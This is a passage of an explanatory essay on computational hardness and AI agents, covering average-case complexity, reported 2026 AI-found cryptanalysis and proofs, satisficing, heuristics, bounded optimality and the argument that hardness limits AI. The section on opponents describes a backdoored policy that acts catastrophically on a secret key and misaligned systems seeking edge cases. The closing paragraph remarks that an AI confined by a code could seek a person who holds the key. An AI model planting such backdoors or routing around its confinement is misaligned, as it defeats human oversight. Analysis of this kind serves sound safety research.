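| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but one-way functions do not exist | No, the teacher can stump Gauss but does not know the answer either |
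| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Yes |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Yes, and the teacher can share the answer with another pupil while Gauss listens |

Internet security depends on Cryptomania being the true world, but nobody has ruled out the other four. Proving P ≠ NP would exclude only the strict form of Algorithmica. Heuristica would still be possible, and in that world NP-complete planning problems would be intractable in the worst case, but agents would rarely encounter the hard instances.

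Attempts to exclude Heuristica have had limited success. The polynomial hierarchy extends NP to games with a fixed number of turns. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if all problems in the hierarchy are easy on average, then all can be solved in at most 2^(O(n/log n)) steps in the worst case, which is faster than exhaustive search but far from polynomial. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, show that reaching polynomial time is equivalent to proving a statement about how hard it is to estimate the length of the shortest fast program for a string. They also show that, as with P versus NP, any proof must use an argument that fails when every program can use an outside source of answers.

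A sufficiently strong method of scrambling programs would connect the worst case to cryptography. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour it came from. Suppose one uses random bits r to scramble a program that always outputs 0, and calls the result f(r). If someone could invert f, they could test whether any formula is satisfiable:

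1. Write a program that outputs 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others, and scramble it.
2. If the formula has no solution, this program also always outputs 0. The inverter cannot distinguish its scrambled form from an output of f, so it usually finds matching random bits.
3. If the formula has a solution, the scrambled program sometimes outputs 1, so no matching random bits exist.

So if SAT is hard in the worst case for randomized algorithms, f is one-way. Ilango and Lombardi (2025), in *Cryptography meets worst-case complexity*, extend this idea to stronger kinds of security. They acknowledge that the idea seems circular, because every known way to do such scrambling relies on assumptions that already imply NP is hard on average.

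### Codes under attack in 2026

No one has proved that the codes in use are secure, so confidence in them comes from years of failed attacks. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a digital signature standard meant to resist quantum computers. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. A strength of k bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^k steps. Halving a strength of 256 bits leaves an attack of about 2^128 steps, which would take about ten trillion years at 10^18 steps a second. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack still takes exponential time and that HAWK's larger versions remain impractical to break.

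Two factoring records were broken in September. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reported on 3 September that Eric Lu had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) challenge number. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used Claude to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time, equivalent to roughly 1,100 processors running throughout. Anyone can check the result in a fraction of a second by multiplying the two 135-digit primes listed in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

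Websites and banks generally use RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits. The tracking site *Is RSA broken? (2026)* attributes the September records to faster engineering. It estimates that RSA-2048 is about 35 billion times harder to break than RSA-896 with the same algorithm, so breaking it would take about 10^12 years of processor time. The site still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December.

That record does not include what the laboratories have kept secret. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat, and withheld the methods. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common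 basis for codes, needs replacing (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

The two companies said that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not share these weaknesses. Some of those standards rely on problems about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points in many dimensions. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a review group of cryptographers, discusses a new quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time. The algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 operations even for the smallest standard keys. Older attacks need fewer operations at that size but are still impractical. As with the refutation of ETH, a much better growth rate did not make the instances in use any easier to solve.

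### Opponents who choose the instance

Rare hard instances matter more if an opponent can look for them. Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that highly capable AI systems with misaligned goals seek out edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario". Yao uses this to defend a worst-case theorem about checking whether an AI system is safe. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that behaves unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false, so the policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. No efficient algorithm can decide this for every formula unless P = NP.

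Capability alone does not make a misaligned system's deployment a worst case, because the same difficulty limits anyone looking for an unsafe input. If a policy reads 100 bits and a hard formula hides its only unsafe input, the system and an inspector face the same 2^100 possible inputs. A more capable system may search better, but an inspector with equally good tools could use the same search to find the flaw first.

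Some of Yao's calculations also assume that inputs arrive at random. Yao estimates that a system with an error rate of one in a billion, making 1,000 decisions a second, fails catastrophically about every 11.6 days. This estimate holds only if nothing steers the system towards or away from the inputs that cause errors. If inputs are random, an inspector can also verify such a rate by testing. About 4.6 billion independent tests without a failure give 99 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, and at 1,000 tests a second they take 53 days.

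An opponent can construct a hard problem instead of searching for one. With a one-way function, the opponent chooses a secret and then publishes a problem whose solution is that secret. Yao describes a policy with a backdoor of this kind, which makes it behave catastrophically only when the input contains a secret key. An inspector would have to break the cryptography to find the backdoor. Any other system without the key would have to do the same to trigger it, so the danger comes from whoever built the policy or obtained the key. Nobody could plant problems this way in Heuristica or Pessiland, where one-way functions don't exist.

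An opponent can also use a solver to find formulas it fails on, as Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved in 2005. Let A be a polynomial-time solver that outputs either a satisfying assignment or "none found". If P ≠ NP, A fails on satisfiable formulas of infinitely many sizes. The opponent can write the statement "A fails on some satisfiable formula of size n" as a formula F, because a computer can check a proposed example by running A on it, and then give F to A. If A finds a solution, that solution contains a formula A fails on. If A finds none although F is satisfiable, A has failed on F itself.

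This attack requires A's program and somewhat more computing time than A uses. F describes a complete run of A, so if A takes a billion steps on formulas of size n, F has at least billions of symbols. F also concerns A's own errors rather than a route or a diagnosis. To make an agent fail at an ordinary task, an opponent would still have to turn F into an instance of that task that the agent has to solve.

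For tractable problems, an agent can often protect itself against hard inputs by making random choices. If Quicksort picks its comparison item at random, it needs about 11,000 comparisons on average for any list of 1,000 different items. An opponent who cannot predict the choices cannot construct a list that reliably takes longer to sort.

Opponents often beat an agent without finding a computationally hard instance. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo, and a later version won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. The attacking program was poor at Go in general, but it led KataGo into blunders that human players could recognize. People learned the method and used it to beat strong Go programs themselves. KataGo's developers trained it against such attacks, but new versions of the attack still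 beat it.

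## Whether aiming for less than the optimum avoids the problem

An agent that cannot find the best option may still find one that is good enough. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Someone looking for a flat might take the first one near work with a rent below some limit. If one flat in 50 qualifies, the search takes about 50 viewings on average, whether the city has a thousand flats or a million.

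How long a satisficer must search depends on how common acceptable options are, and in a planning problem they can be extremely rare. Satisficing is therefore not tractable in general. The PSPACE theorem for POMDPs covers satisficing because it concerns whether a policy worth at least k exists. A satisficer that found such a policy whenever one existed, and otherwise reported that there was none, would answer that question.

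A low level does not help if the rewards are all or nothing. In the repeated tests of Lusena and colleagues, for example, a level of one millionth is as hard to reach as a level of 1. Knowing that an acceptable option exists doesn't help either. If a fast program found a solution to every satisfiable formula, one could decide whether a given formula is satisfiable by running the program on it, stopping at the time limit and checking the output.

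Simon suggested that people lower their aspiration level when a search goes badly. An agent that does this always ends up with something, but nothing guarantees how good it will be.

### How low the level must be

Some problems have a sharp boundary between easy and hard levels of success. Take a 3-SAT formula with 400 clauses, each containing three different variables. A random assignment satisfies seven eighths of them on average, or 350. A program can always reach at least 350 by setting the variables one at a time, each time choosing a value that keeps the expected number of true clauses from falling. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed percentage above seven eighths is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to satisfy even 88 percent of the clauses in every formula whose clauses can all be satisfied together.

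*Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) uses variants of SAT to show that demanding perfection is neither necessary nor sufficient for intractability. With at most two literals per clause, finding an assignment that satisfies every clause is easy if one exists. If none exists, satisfying as many clauses as possible is NP-hard. The problem becomes tractable again if the clauses are short and the aspiration level is low enough.

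| Task | Is there an efficient algorithm? |
|---|---|
| Satisfy every clause, at most three literals each | Only if P = NP |
| Satisfy every clause, at most two literals each | Yes |
| Satisfy as many clauses as possible, at most two literals each | Only if P = NP |
| Satisfy 87.5 percent of clauses, exactly three variables each | Yes |
| Satisfy 88 percent of clauses whenever all can be true, exactly three variables each | Only if P = NP |

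Another modest-sounding aim is to be right slightly more often than chance. Suppose a randomized program could tell whether a formula is satisfiable with probability 51 percent, whatever the formula. The majority answer from 35,000 independent runs would be right with probability above 99.9 percent, so the program would be almost as useful as a perfect one. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore class this task as intractable too. This argument holds only for a fixed margin over chance. A margin that shrinks exponentially with the number of variables is easy to achieve but useless.

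### Heuristics

A heuristic is a fast procedure that gives the right answer in some cases but not all. Cognitive scientists often turn to heuristics when their theory of a mental ability proves intractable. Paul Thagard's theory of coherence, for example, describes people as accepting and rejecting beliefs to satisfy as many constraints between them as possible. This optimization problem is NP-hard, and Thagard proposed fast approximate methods for solving it.

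Van Rooij and colleagues object that it is contradictory to say people compute an intractable function f by using a heuristic. Computing f means giving f's answer on every input, and the heuristic gives a different answer on some inputs. The heuristic therefore computes a different function, which is tractable, while f remains as intractable as before.

They also rule out three ways in which a heuristic might come close enough to f, assuming P ≠ NP. It cannot be wrong on only finitely many inputs, because a table could then correct those errors. It also cannot always come within a fixed number of changes of the right answer. Suppose a heuristic for 100 beliefs never got more than three of them wrong. A program could try every way of changing up to three beliefs, count the satisfied constraints each time, and keep the best result. There are only 166,751 combinations, so the program would solve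 the original problem quickly. Finally, a fixed set of heuristics does not help even if at least one of them is right on each input, because the agent would need a fast way to tell which one. For satisfiability, answers are easy to check, so no such set exists.

The second proof measures error by the number of wrong beliefs, not by how many fewer constraints they satisfy. Two sets of beliefs can disagree about half their members and still satisfy almost the same number of constraints. The argument shows that a fast agent does not compute the optimum, which is a serious problem for a psychologist who claims that it does. It does not show whether the agent does nearly as well.

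### Choosing the right heuristics

A heuristic can work very well in the right setting. People and dogs catch a ball by running so that the angle of their gaze to it stays constant, without calculating its path. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that the mind contains an "adaptive toolbox" of such methods, each suited to certain situations. An agent that relies on heuristics therefore needs a good toolbox, and Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) prove in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* that finding one is NP-hard.

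Their heuristics are short lists of cues, each with an action. A list for dealing with strangers might run "if he asks for money, refuse; if he smiles, trust him; otherwise, wait". The agent takes the action for the first cue that applies. Another list of the same kind selects the heuristic. An environment is a set of situations, each with certain events and satisfactory actions. A toolbox's score is the fraction of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action.

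The proof translates a known NP-hard problem, which amounts to placing fire stations in at most k towns so that every town has a station or borders on a town that has one. The simplest version uses a single heuristic with at most k cues:

1. There is one event for each town.
2. There is one situation for each town. The events in it are those of the town itself and its neighbours, and the agent should act.
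3. In one further situation there are no events, and the agent should do nothing.

If k stations cover every town, the agent can use their events as cues, act when it sees any of them, and otherwise do nothing. Conversely, if a heuristic with k cues is always right, every town's situation must contain at least one cue event, because the agent could not otherwise distinguish it from the situation with no events. Stations in the towns of those cue events therefore cover every town.

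Rich and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard for any required score above zero, but this result is weaker than it sounds. If the agent has ten actions and every situation has a satisfactory one, some single action is satisfactory in at least a tenth of the situations, and the agent can find it by counting the situations in which each action is satisfactory. A required score of 10 percent can therefore be hard to reach only if some situations have no satisfactory action. For example, if 900 such situations are added to 100 that do have a satisfactory action, the agent must succeed in all 100 to score 10 percent.

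The problem is still NP-hard under two conditions in which toolboxes supposedly evolved. In the first, a good enough toolbox certainly exists. In the second, the agent already has a good toolbox and only one event, situation or action changes. If adjusting to each small change were easy, one could easily find a toolbox for any environment by building the environment up piece by piece and adjusting the toolbox after each addition. A small change in the environment can thus require a completely different toolbox, and a process that makes only small improvements may get stuck.

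### Paying the cost in advance

Defenders of heuristics reply that the agent never has to solve this problem itself, because evolution, training or trial and error has already solved it, and only for the environments the agent meets. The computation is then spread over many decisions. If a search for good heuristics takes 10^20 steps and the resulting agents make 10^15 decisions, the search adds only 100,000 steps per decision.

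*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) argues that aiming for less than the optimum shifts the difficulty to finding a good enough design for the mind. The paper considers three theories on which evolution supplies a fast mind: the adaptive toolbox, a mind of many specialized modules, and "resource-rational" heuristics that balance the quality of a decision against the computation needed to make it. For all three, finding a good enough design is NP-hard. Evolution is a randomized search, so it cannot reliably solve such problems in a feasible amount of time unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP.

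By contrast, they prove that finding a design for a perfect optimizer is easy, because a program that tries every action is short and works in every environment. But that program would take astronomically long to make each decision.

These theorems cover all possible environments, but evolution had to deal with only one history of environments, which may have been an easy instance. Both papers accept this, and the later one suggests that the world must be "friendly" to agents in some way that nobody has yet specified. Luck is a poor explanation for evolution's success, as it would be for a coin landing tails 100 times in a row. The lack of a better explanation leaves a gap in a theory of the human mind, but it does less to limit agents in general, since an agent can use a good heuristic without anyone knowing why the search for it succeeded.

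### The best program for a given machine

Instead of asking which action is best, one can ask which program is best for the machine that has to run it. Russell and Subramanian call an agent bounded-optimal if its program is

argmax over l in L(M) of Σ_E p(E) × U(l, M, E)

Here L(M) is the set of programs that machine M can run, p(E) is the probability of meeting environment E, and U(l, M, E) is the value of the outcome when M runs program l in E. A perfect optimizer maximizes the same sum but chooses from all possible ways of acting, including those that no program could compute in time. In the bounded version, slow computation lowers U, as when a chess program loses on time.

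A bounded-optimal program always exists for a machine with finite memory. A computer with eight megabytes has 67,108,864 bits, so it can hold at most 2^67,108,864 different programs. Among finitely many programs, at least one has the highest value.

Finding the best program for a given machine can be hard. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for a satisfying assignment of one particular formula and nothing for any other output, and the machine can store an assignment but is too slow to search for one. The best program prints a satisfying assignment if there is one, so a designer who could always find the best program could solve SAT. Russell and Subramanian also expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve except for simple kinds of program.

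One simple case has been worked out in full for a machine that sorts letters. The machine has several rules for reading an address, and when the next letter arrives it must act on the best result so far. If three rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and the next letter always arrives after 8 seconds, the machine should run only the slowest rule. If the letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds, the slowest rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The best choice is then to run the 2-second rule followed by the 5-second rule, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. In simulations with 40 neural networks as the rules, the best sequence did about 7 percent better than the best single network at the most productive sorting speed, with no extra computing power.

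Finding the best sequence for n rules takes about n^2 steps under some common arrival distributions, such as the exponential. The rules can also come from training. If each learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's value is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is within 0.04 of the best one.

Bounded optimality does not measure how well an agent performs in absolute terms. The best program for a pocket calculator is bounded-optimal even though it cannot play chess. The standard also depends on p, so a program may stop being bounded-optimal when the environment changes.

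### AIXItl

Marcus Hutter's AIXItl is a general method for building an agent that does at least as well as every program in a given class. It is a computable version of AIXI, an ideal agent that uses a form of the universal distribution as its prior and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Both AIXI and that prior are uncomputable.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl as choosing among all programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl runs them all and takes the action with the highest estimate. A program that always output an enormous estimate would be chosen every time, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a certain length and admits only programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their reward.

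Each decision takes about t × 2^l steps. If programs are 100 bits long, roughly the length of a 12-letter word, and t is a billion, a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need 40 trillion years per decision. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, the initial search for proofs of up to p bits takes on the order of p^2 × 2^p steps, or about 10^307 steps for 1,000 bits.

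Since 2^l does not depend on how difficult the task is, AIXItl is in one sense only a constant factor slower than the programs it competes with. Russell and Subramanian define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, that allows for constant factors. A program meets it if, on a machine k times as fast, it does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. They add that this is satisfactory only if k is not enormous, and AIXItl shows why they need that condition, since 2^l is enormous unless l is very small. AIXItl is also not guaranteed to match a good program if nobody can prove that the program's estimates are modest.

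### Beliefs for limited reasoners

The usual theory of rational belief assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the problem with a choice between a certain payment of 0.6 and a payment equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. On the usual theory, the agent should compute the digit and take the bet if it is 1. That computation is probably infeasible, and an agent that cannot predict the digit should take the 0.6.

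Unlimited logical knowledge can lead to contradiction. Suppose option A pays 1/2, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. B is better if the agent knows that it will choose A, and A is better if it knows that it will choose B. So no agent can always know its own choice and always take the better option.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard called logical induction, which treats an agent's probabilities for mathematical statements as prices for bets. The agent meets the standard if no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. Oesterheld and colleagues extend this approach to decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices, and each time it picks an option and estimates its reward. It considers many hypotheses, which are efficient programs that also recommend an option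 and predict its reward. It must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

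Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a new, remote digit of π and a known payment x, which varies. One hypothesis always recommends the known payment and correctly predicts x, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x every time. Another always recommends the digit and predicts 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, 10,000 tests of this hypothesis yield about 5,000, or 100 more than predicted, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it either. The same holds for predictions of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 1/2, and by the first condition the agent must also earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the digit when x is below 1/2 and the known payment when x is above 1/2, with exceptions that become negligible in the long run.

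An agent with limited computing power can meet this standard, because it competes only with efficient hypotheses. If none of them solves a hard planning problem, the agent need not solve it either. But the standard constrains only long-run behavior, so an agent that chooses badly a trillion times may still meet it. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory can tell an agent how best to spend, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes a similar gap in logical induction, which sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will take.

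### Deciding how long to deliberate

An agent with limited time also has to decide when to stop thinking. It could compare the expected benefit of each further computation with the time it would take, as the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971. But that comparison also takes time, so the agent would have to decide whether to make it, and that decision would take time too, and so on without end.

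Even the first step of this regress can take more time than it saves. If an agent has time for ten of 20 possible computations, and their order matters, it can choose among about 670 billion sequences. Comparing them all would take far longer than carrying out all 20 computations. Gigerenzer and others conclude that accounting for the resources a decision uses makes optimization harder, but a constraint can also simplify a problem. When the letter-sorting machine's deadline is known, it only has to pick the best rule that finishes in time.

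The regress is a problem for the idea that an agent could justify every choice about how long to think. A physical agent never gets stuck in it, because its program always does something next. The simplest way to end the regress is a fixed rule, such as a chess program's limit on how far it looks ahead. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who developed the resource-rational theory, instead propose a heuristic for choosing heuristics. They assume evolution supplied good decision methods, so the proofs by Rich and colleagues apply to their proposal.

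Bounded optimality ends the regress of deciding how long to think by counting all thinking as part of the program. If a program spends a second deciding how long to think, that second lowers its value like any other delay. The best program for a given machine therefore spends whatever amount of time on such decisions gives it the highest value, which may be none. The designer looking for this program must also decide when to stop looking, but only once rather than before every action.

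Russell and Subramanian also show how an agent can do well without knowing how much time it has. It runs a program designed for a deadline of one second, then one for two seconds, then four, eight and so on, and keeps the best result. A machine four times as fast is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline, because whenever time runs out, the agent has already finished a program designed for at least that much time. This works if the agent gets a signal when time is up. If instead each second of thinking lowers the value of the result by the same amount, as when a taxi is waiting, the agent needs an aspiration level at which it accepts a result and stops. Someone has to calculate that level beforehand.

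## How much an agent loses by missing the optimum

An agent that misses the best option may lose almost nothing or almost everything, depending on the problem. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is NP-hard. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, yet programs have found a provably shortest tour for an instance of that size. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, also cites a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length.

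A program can prove that a tour is at most a certain percentage longer than the shortest one without knowing the shortest, because it can calculate a lower limit on the length of any tour. Every tour uses two roads at each city, so no tour can be shorter than the total obtained by adding up the two shortest roads at every city and dividing by two. Linear programming gives much tighter limits.

No known efficient algorithm comes close to guaranteeing 0.0474 percent on every instance. An algorithm that Nicos Christofides published in 1976 guarantees a tour at most 50 percent longer than the shortest, provided that going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third. If the distances can be arbitrary, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed percentage unless P = NP. With such a guarantee, one could make certain roads very long and use the algorithm to determine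 whether any tour avoids them, which is an NP-complete problem.

### The best possible guarantee

For some problems, theorists know exactly how good a guarantee can be. One is Max-Cut, in which the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible join points in different groups. A manager might face it when dividing staff between two offices to keep apart as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Tossing a coin for each person separates half the pairs on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient algorithm that achieves at least 87.8 percent of the optimum on average, whatever the network:

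1. Place the points on a sphere, usually in many dimensions, with linked points as nearly opposite each other as possible. A link whose ends are at an angle θ scores (1 - cos θ)/2, and the algorithm maximizes the total score.
2. Cut the sphere in half with a random plane through its centre. The points on each side form one group.

The highest total score is at least the number of links in the best cut. Placing one group at the north pole and the other at the south pole gives each cut link a score of 1 and every other link 0. The random plane separates the ends of a link with probability θ/180°, so each link's chance of being cut is at least its score multiplied by

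min over θ of (θ/180°) / ((1 - cos θ)/2) ≈ 0.878

The minimum occurs at about 134 degrees, where a link scores 0.845 and the plane cuts it with probability 0.742. The algorithm often does better than this minimum. When three points are all linked, it places them 120 degrees apart and cuts two links on average, which is the optimum. In their tests on random networks, Goemans and Williamson usually got within 4 percent of the best cut.

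For a long time nobody knew whether a better algorithm could guarantee, say, 90 percent of the optimum. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), the best earlier NP-hardness result for Max-Cut ruled out only guarantees above 16/17, or 94.1 percent. A stronger result depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

The Unique Games Conjecture concerns equations such as x - y = 3 (mod p), where numbers wrap around to zero at p, like the hours on a clock. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces a simple version: if p is a large enough constant, it is NP-hard to satisfy even 1 percent of the equations in a system where some assignment satisfies 99 percent. It is called "unique" because the value of x in such an equation determines y.

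If some assignment satisfies every equation, it is easy to find one by trying each of the p values for one variable and following the equations to all the others. If 1 percent of the equations have to fail, a chain of 100 equations includes none of them only about 37 percent of the time, and a single failing equation makes the values after it wrong.

To get from these equations to Max-Cut, the proof replaces each variable with 2^p points, one for each string of p bits. It links strings that differ in about 84.5 percent of their bits, after rearranging the bits to match the equations. If an assignment satisfies nearly all the equations, splitting each variable's points by the bit at the position given by its value (the seventh bit if the value is 7) cuts nearly 84.5 percent of the links. A cut that does not depend much on any single bit, such as one based on whether most bits are 1, can cut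 only about 74.2 percent. Any better cut must depend noticeably on a few bits, and values chosen from those bits can satisfy more than 1 percent of the equations. A program that always found a cut more than 0.742/0.845, or 87.8 percent, as large as the best one could therefore distinguish nearly satisfiable systems from those in which no assignment satisfies more than 1 percent of the equations.

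In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra extended this to every problem where the goal is to satisfy as many constraints of a given kind as possible (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, 2026). If the conjecture is true, a version of the same two-step method gives the best possible guarantee for each of these problems.

### The proof and its readers

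On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture, which an internal model had found, along with hundreds of other results. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a second proof from the same release, which shows without using the conjecture that guaranteeing any fixed percentage above 87.8 for Max-Cut is NP-hard. A third concerns Vertex Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every link, such as the fewest corners where a city could put cameras to overlook every street. A simple method is to pick any uncovered street, put cameras at both ends, and repeat. It uses at most twice the minimum number of cameras, because every solution needs a camera on at least one end of each street picked. The model proved that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

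| Task | What an efficient algorithm can guarantee | Can one guarantee more? |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 87.8 percent of the best cut | Only if P = NP |
| Vertex Cover | At most twice the smallest number of points | No fixed factor below two, unless P = NP |
| Satisfying clauses with exactly three variables | 87.5 percent of the clauses | Only if P = NP |
| Finding the value of the best policy in a POMDP with a finite horizon | No fixed fraction | Only if P = PSPACE |

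The proof of the conjecture turns 3-SAT formulas into systems of equations. As in earlier proofs of this kind, the assignment must be written in a redundant code, as a long table, and the equations compare pairs of its entries. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, identifies the main new idea as a code with a special kind of random disturbance. The disturbance rarely changes an entry in a correctly encoded table, but it often changes one in an incorrectly encoded table unless that table has a simple structure, a case that an existing theorem handles.

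Rumours of the proof had circulated for weeks. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, began getting messages about the proof on 11 September, and three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. The proof was released with a Lean version containing 475 files by Xie's count. Lean checks every step, but people still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they meant, as Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop*.

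Understanding the proof took people longer. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently nobody had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, could not read the paper without help from an AI. On 22 October Buhai and colleagues still wrote "if this proof is correct". By the end of the month Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad and others, and explained it in two lectures at the Simons Institute in Berkeley.

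The result means that, unless P = NP, no agent can offer a better guarantee for Max-Cut than a program from the 1990s. But it does not identify any particular network on which an agent must lose 12 percent. Xie notes that the exponent in the size of the equation systems grows like a tower of powers as the permitted share of failing equations shrinks, so even a small formula may produce a system too large to store. The limit is also less strict for sparse networks. Buhai and colleagues proved that if no point has more than d links, an efficient algorithm can beat 87.8 percent by an amount roughly proportional to 1/d, and that this is close to the best possible. Their algorithm shifts the dividing line slightly for each point, depending on where its neighbours lie.

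### The argument from hardness to weak AI

Many people have argued that computational hardness will keep AI from becoming much more capable than humans. If each extra variable doubles the work, then doubling the computing power makes room for only one more variable. The argument came up in a mailing-list thread as early as 2005, and Gwern discusses a later version by the writer Ramez Naam.

Naam applied this to the design of intelligence. He considered an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it, and supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. He wrote that such an AI could design a successor only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. If one unit of intelligence can design a mind of intelligence 1, two units can design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is roughly 70 percent of 2. Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself,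 which would give an equally intelligent successor. It could also spend more computing time on the design.

Gwern reconstructs the general argument as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are hard in the sense of complexity theory.
2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
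4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, even a large number of very advanced AI systems would change little. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers every premise doubtful or false.

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, defends a related view in Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, though he does not rely on shrinking returns. He argues that hard problems are so common in nature that they will limit any AI, as they limit people, and that engineers could also deliberately build barriers from them, as cryptographers do. He thinks people who fear a superintelligence usually assume it has "godlike computational powers" that no entity can have.

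### What an agent can do without exact answers

Programs often do very well on the three hard problems Adams gives as examples: the travelling salesman, SAT, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. They find nearly shortest tours through millions of cities. For packing, a known algorithm guarantees at least 99 percent of the best value, and for 100 items it needs on the order of 100^3/0.01 steps, or a hundred million. For SAT, Gwern quotes results from a planner that translates its problems into formulas. One problem about satellites became a formula with 19.89 million variables and 70 million clauses, and the solver found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, without undoing a choice.

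Programs beat people at chess and Go, even though the general versions of both games are computationally hard. Gwern makes this point in reply to Nathan Myhrvold, a writer and former Microsoft executive, who argued that people who work on problems that are hard in this sense need never fear running out of work. Myhrvold also named chess and Go as the most impressive achievements of AI so far.

Two agents can also face the same growth in difficulty and still differ greatly in speed. Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so they do not distinguish a program from one that takes a million times as long. The benefit of being a million times faster depends on how quickly the work grows. If each new variable doubles the work, the faster agent can handle only 20 more variables in the same time. If each adds 1 percent, it can handle nearly 1,400 more, and if the work grows as n^3, it can handle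 instances 100 times as large. Gwern's reply is therefore weak for problems where the work really doubles with every variable, but strong where it grows more slowly.

An agent can often replace a hard problem with an easier one. A self-driving car that sees less well than a person can carry a laser scanner, and a warehouse owner can paint lines on the floor for robots to follow. Gwern also cites espionage. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency gained access to encrypted messages by bugging computers while they were being shipped, tapping private cables and obtaining keys through legal orders, none of which required factoring a large number. Adams's barriers would have the same weakness, since an AI confined by a code could look for a person who knows the key.

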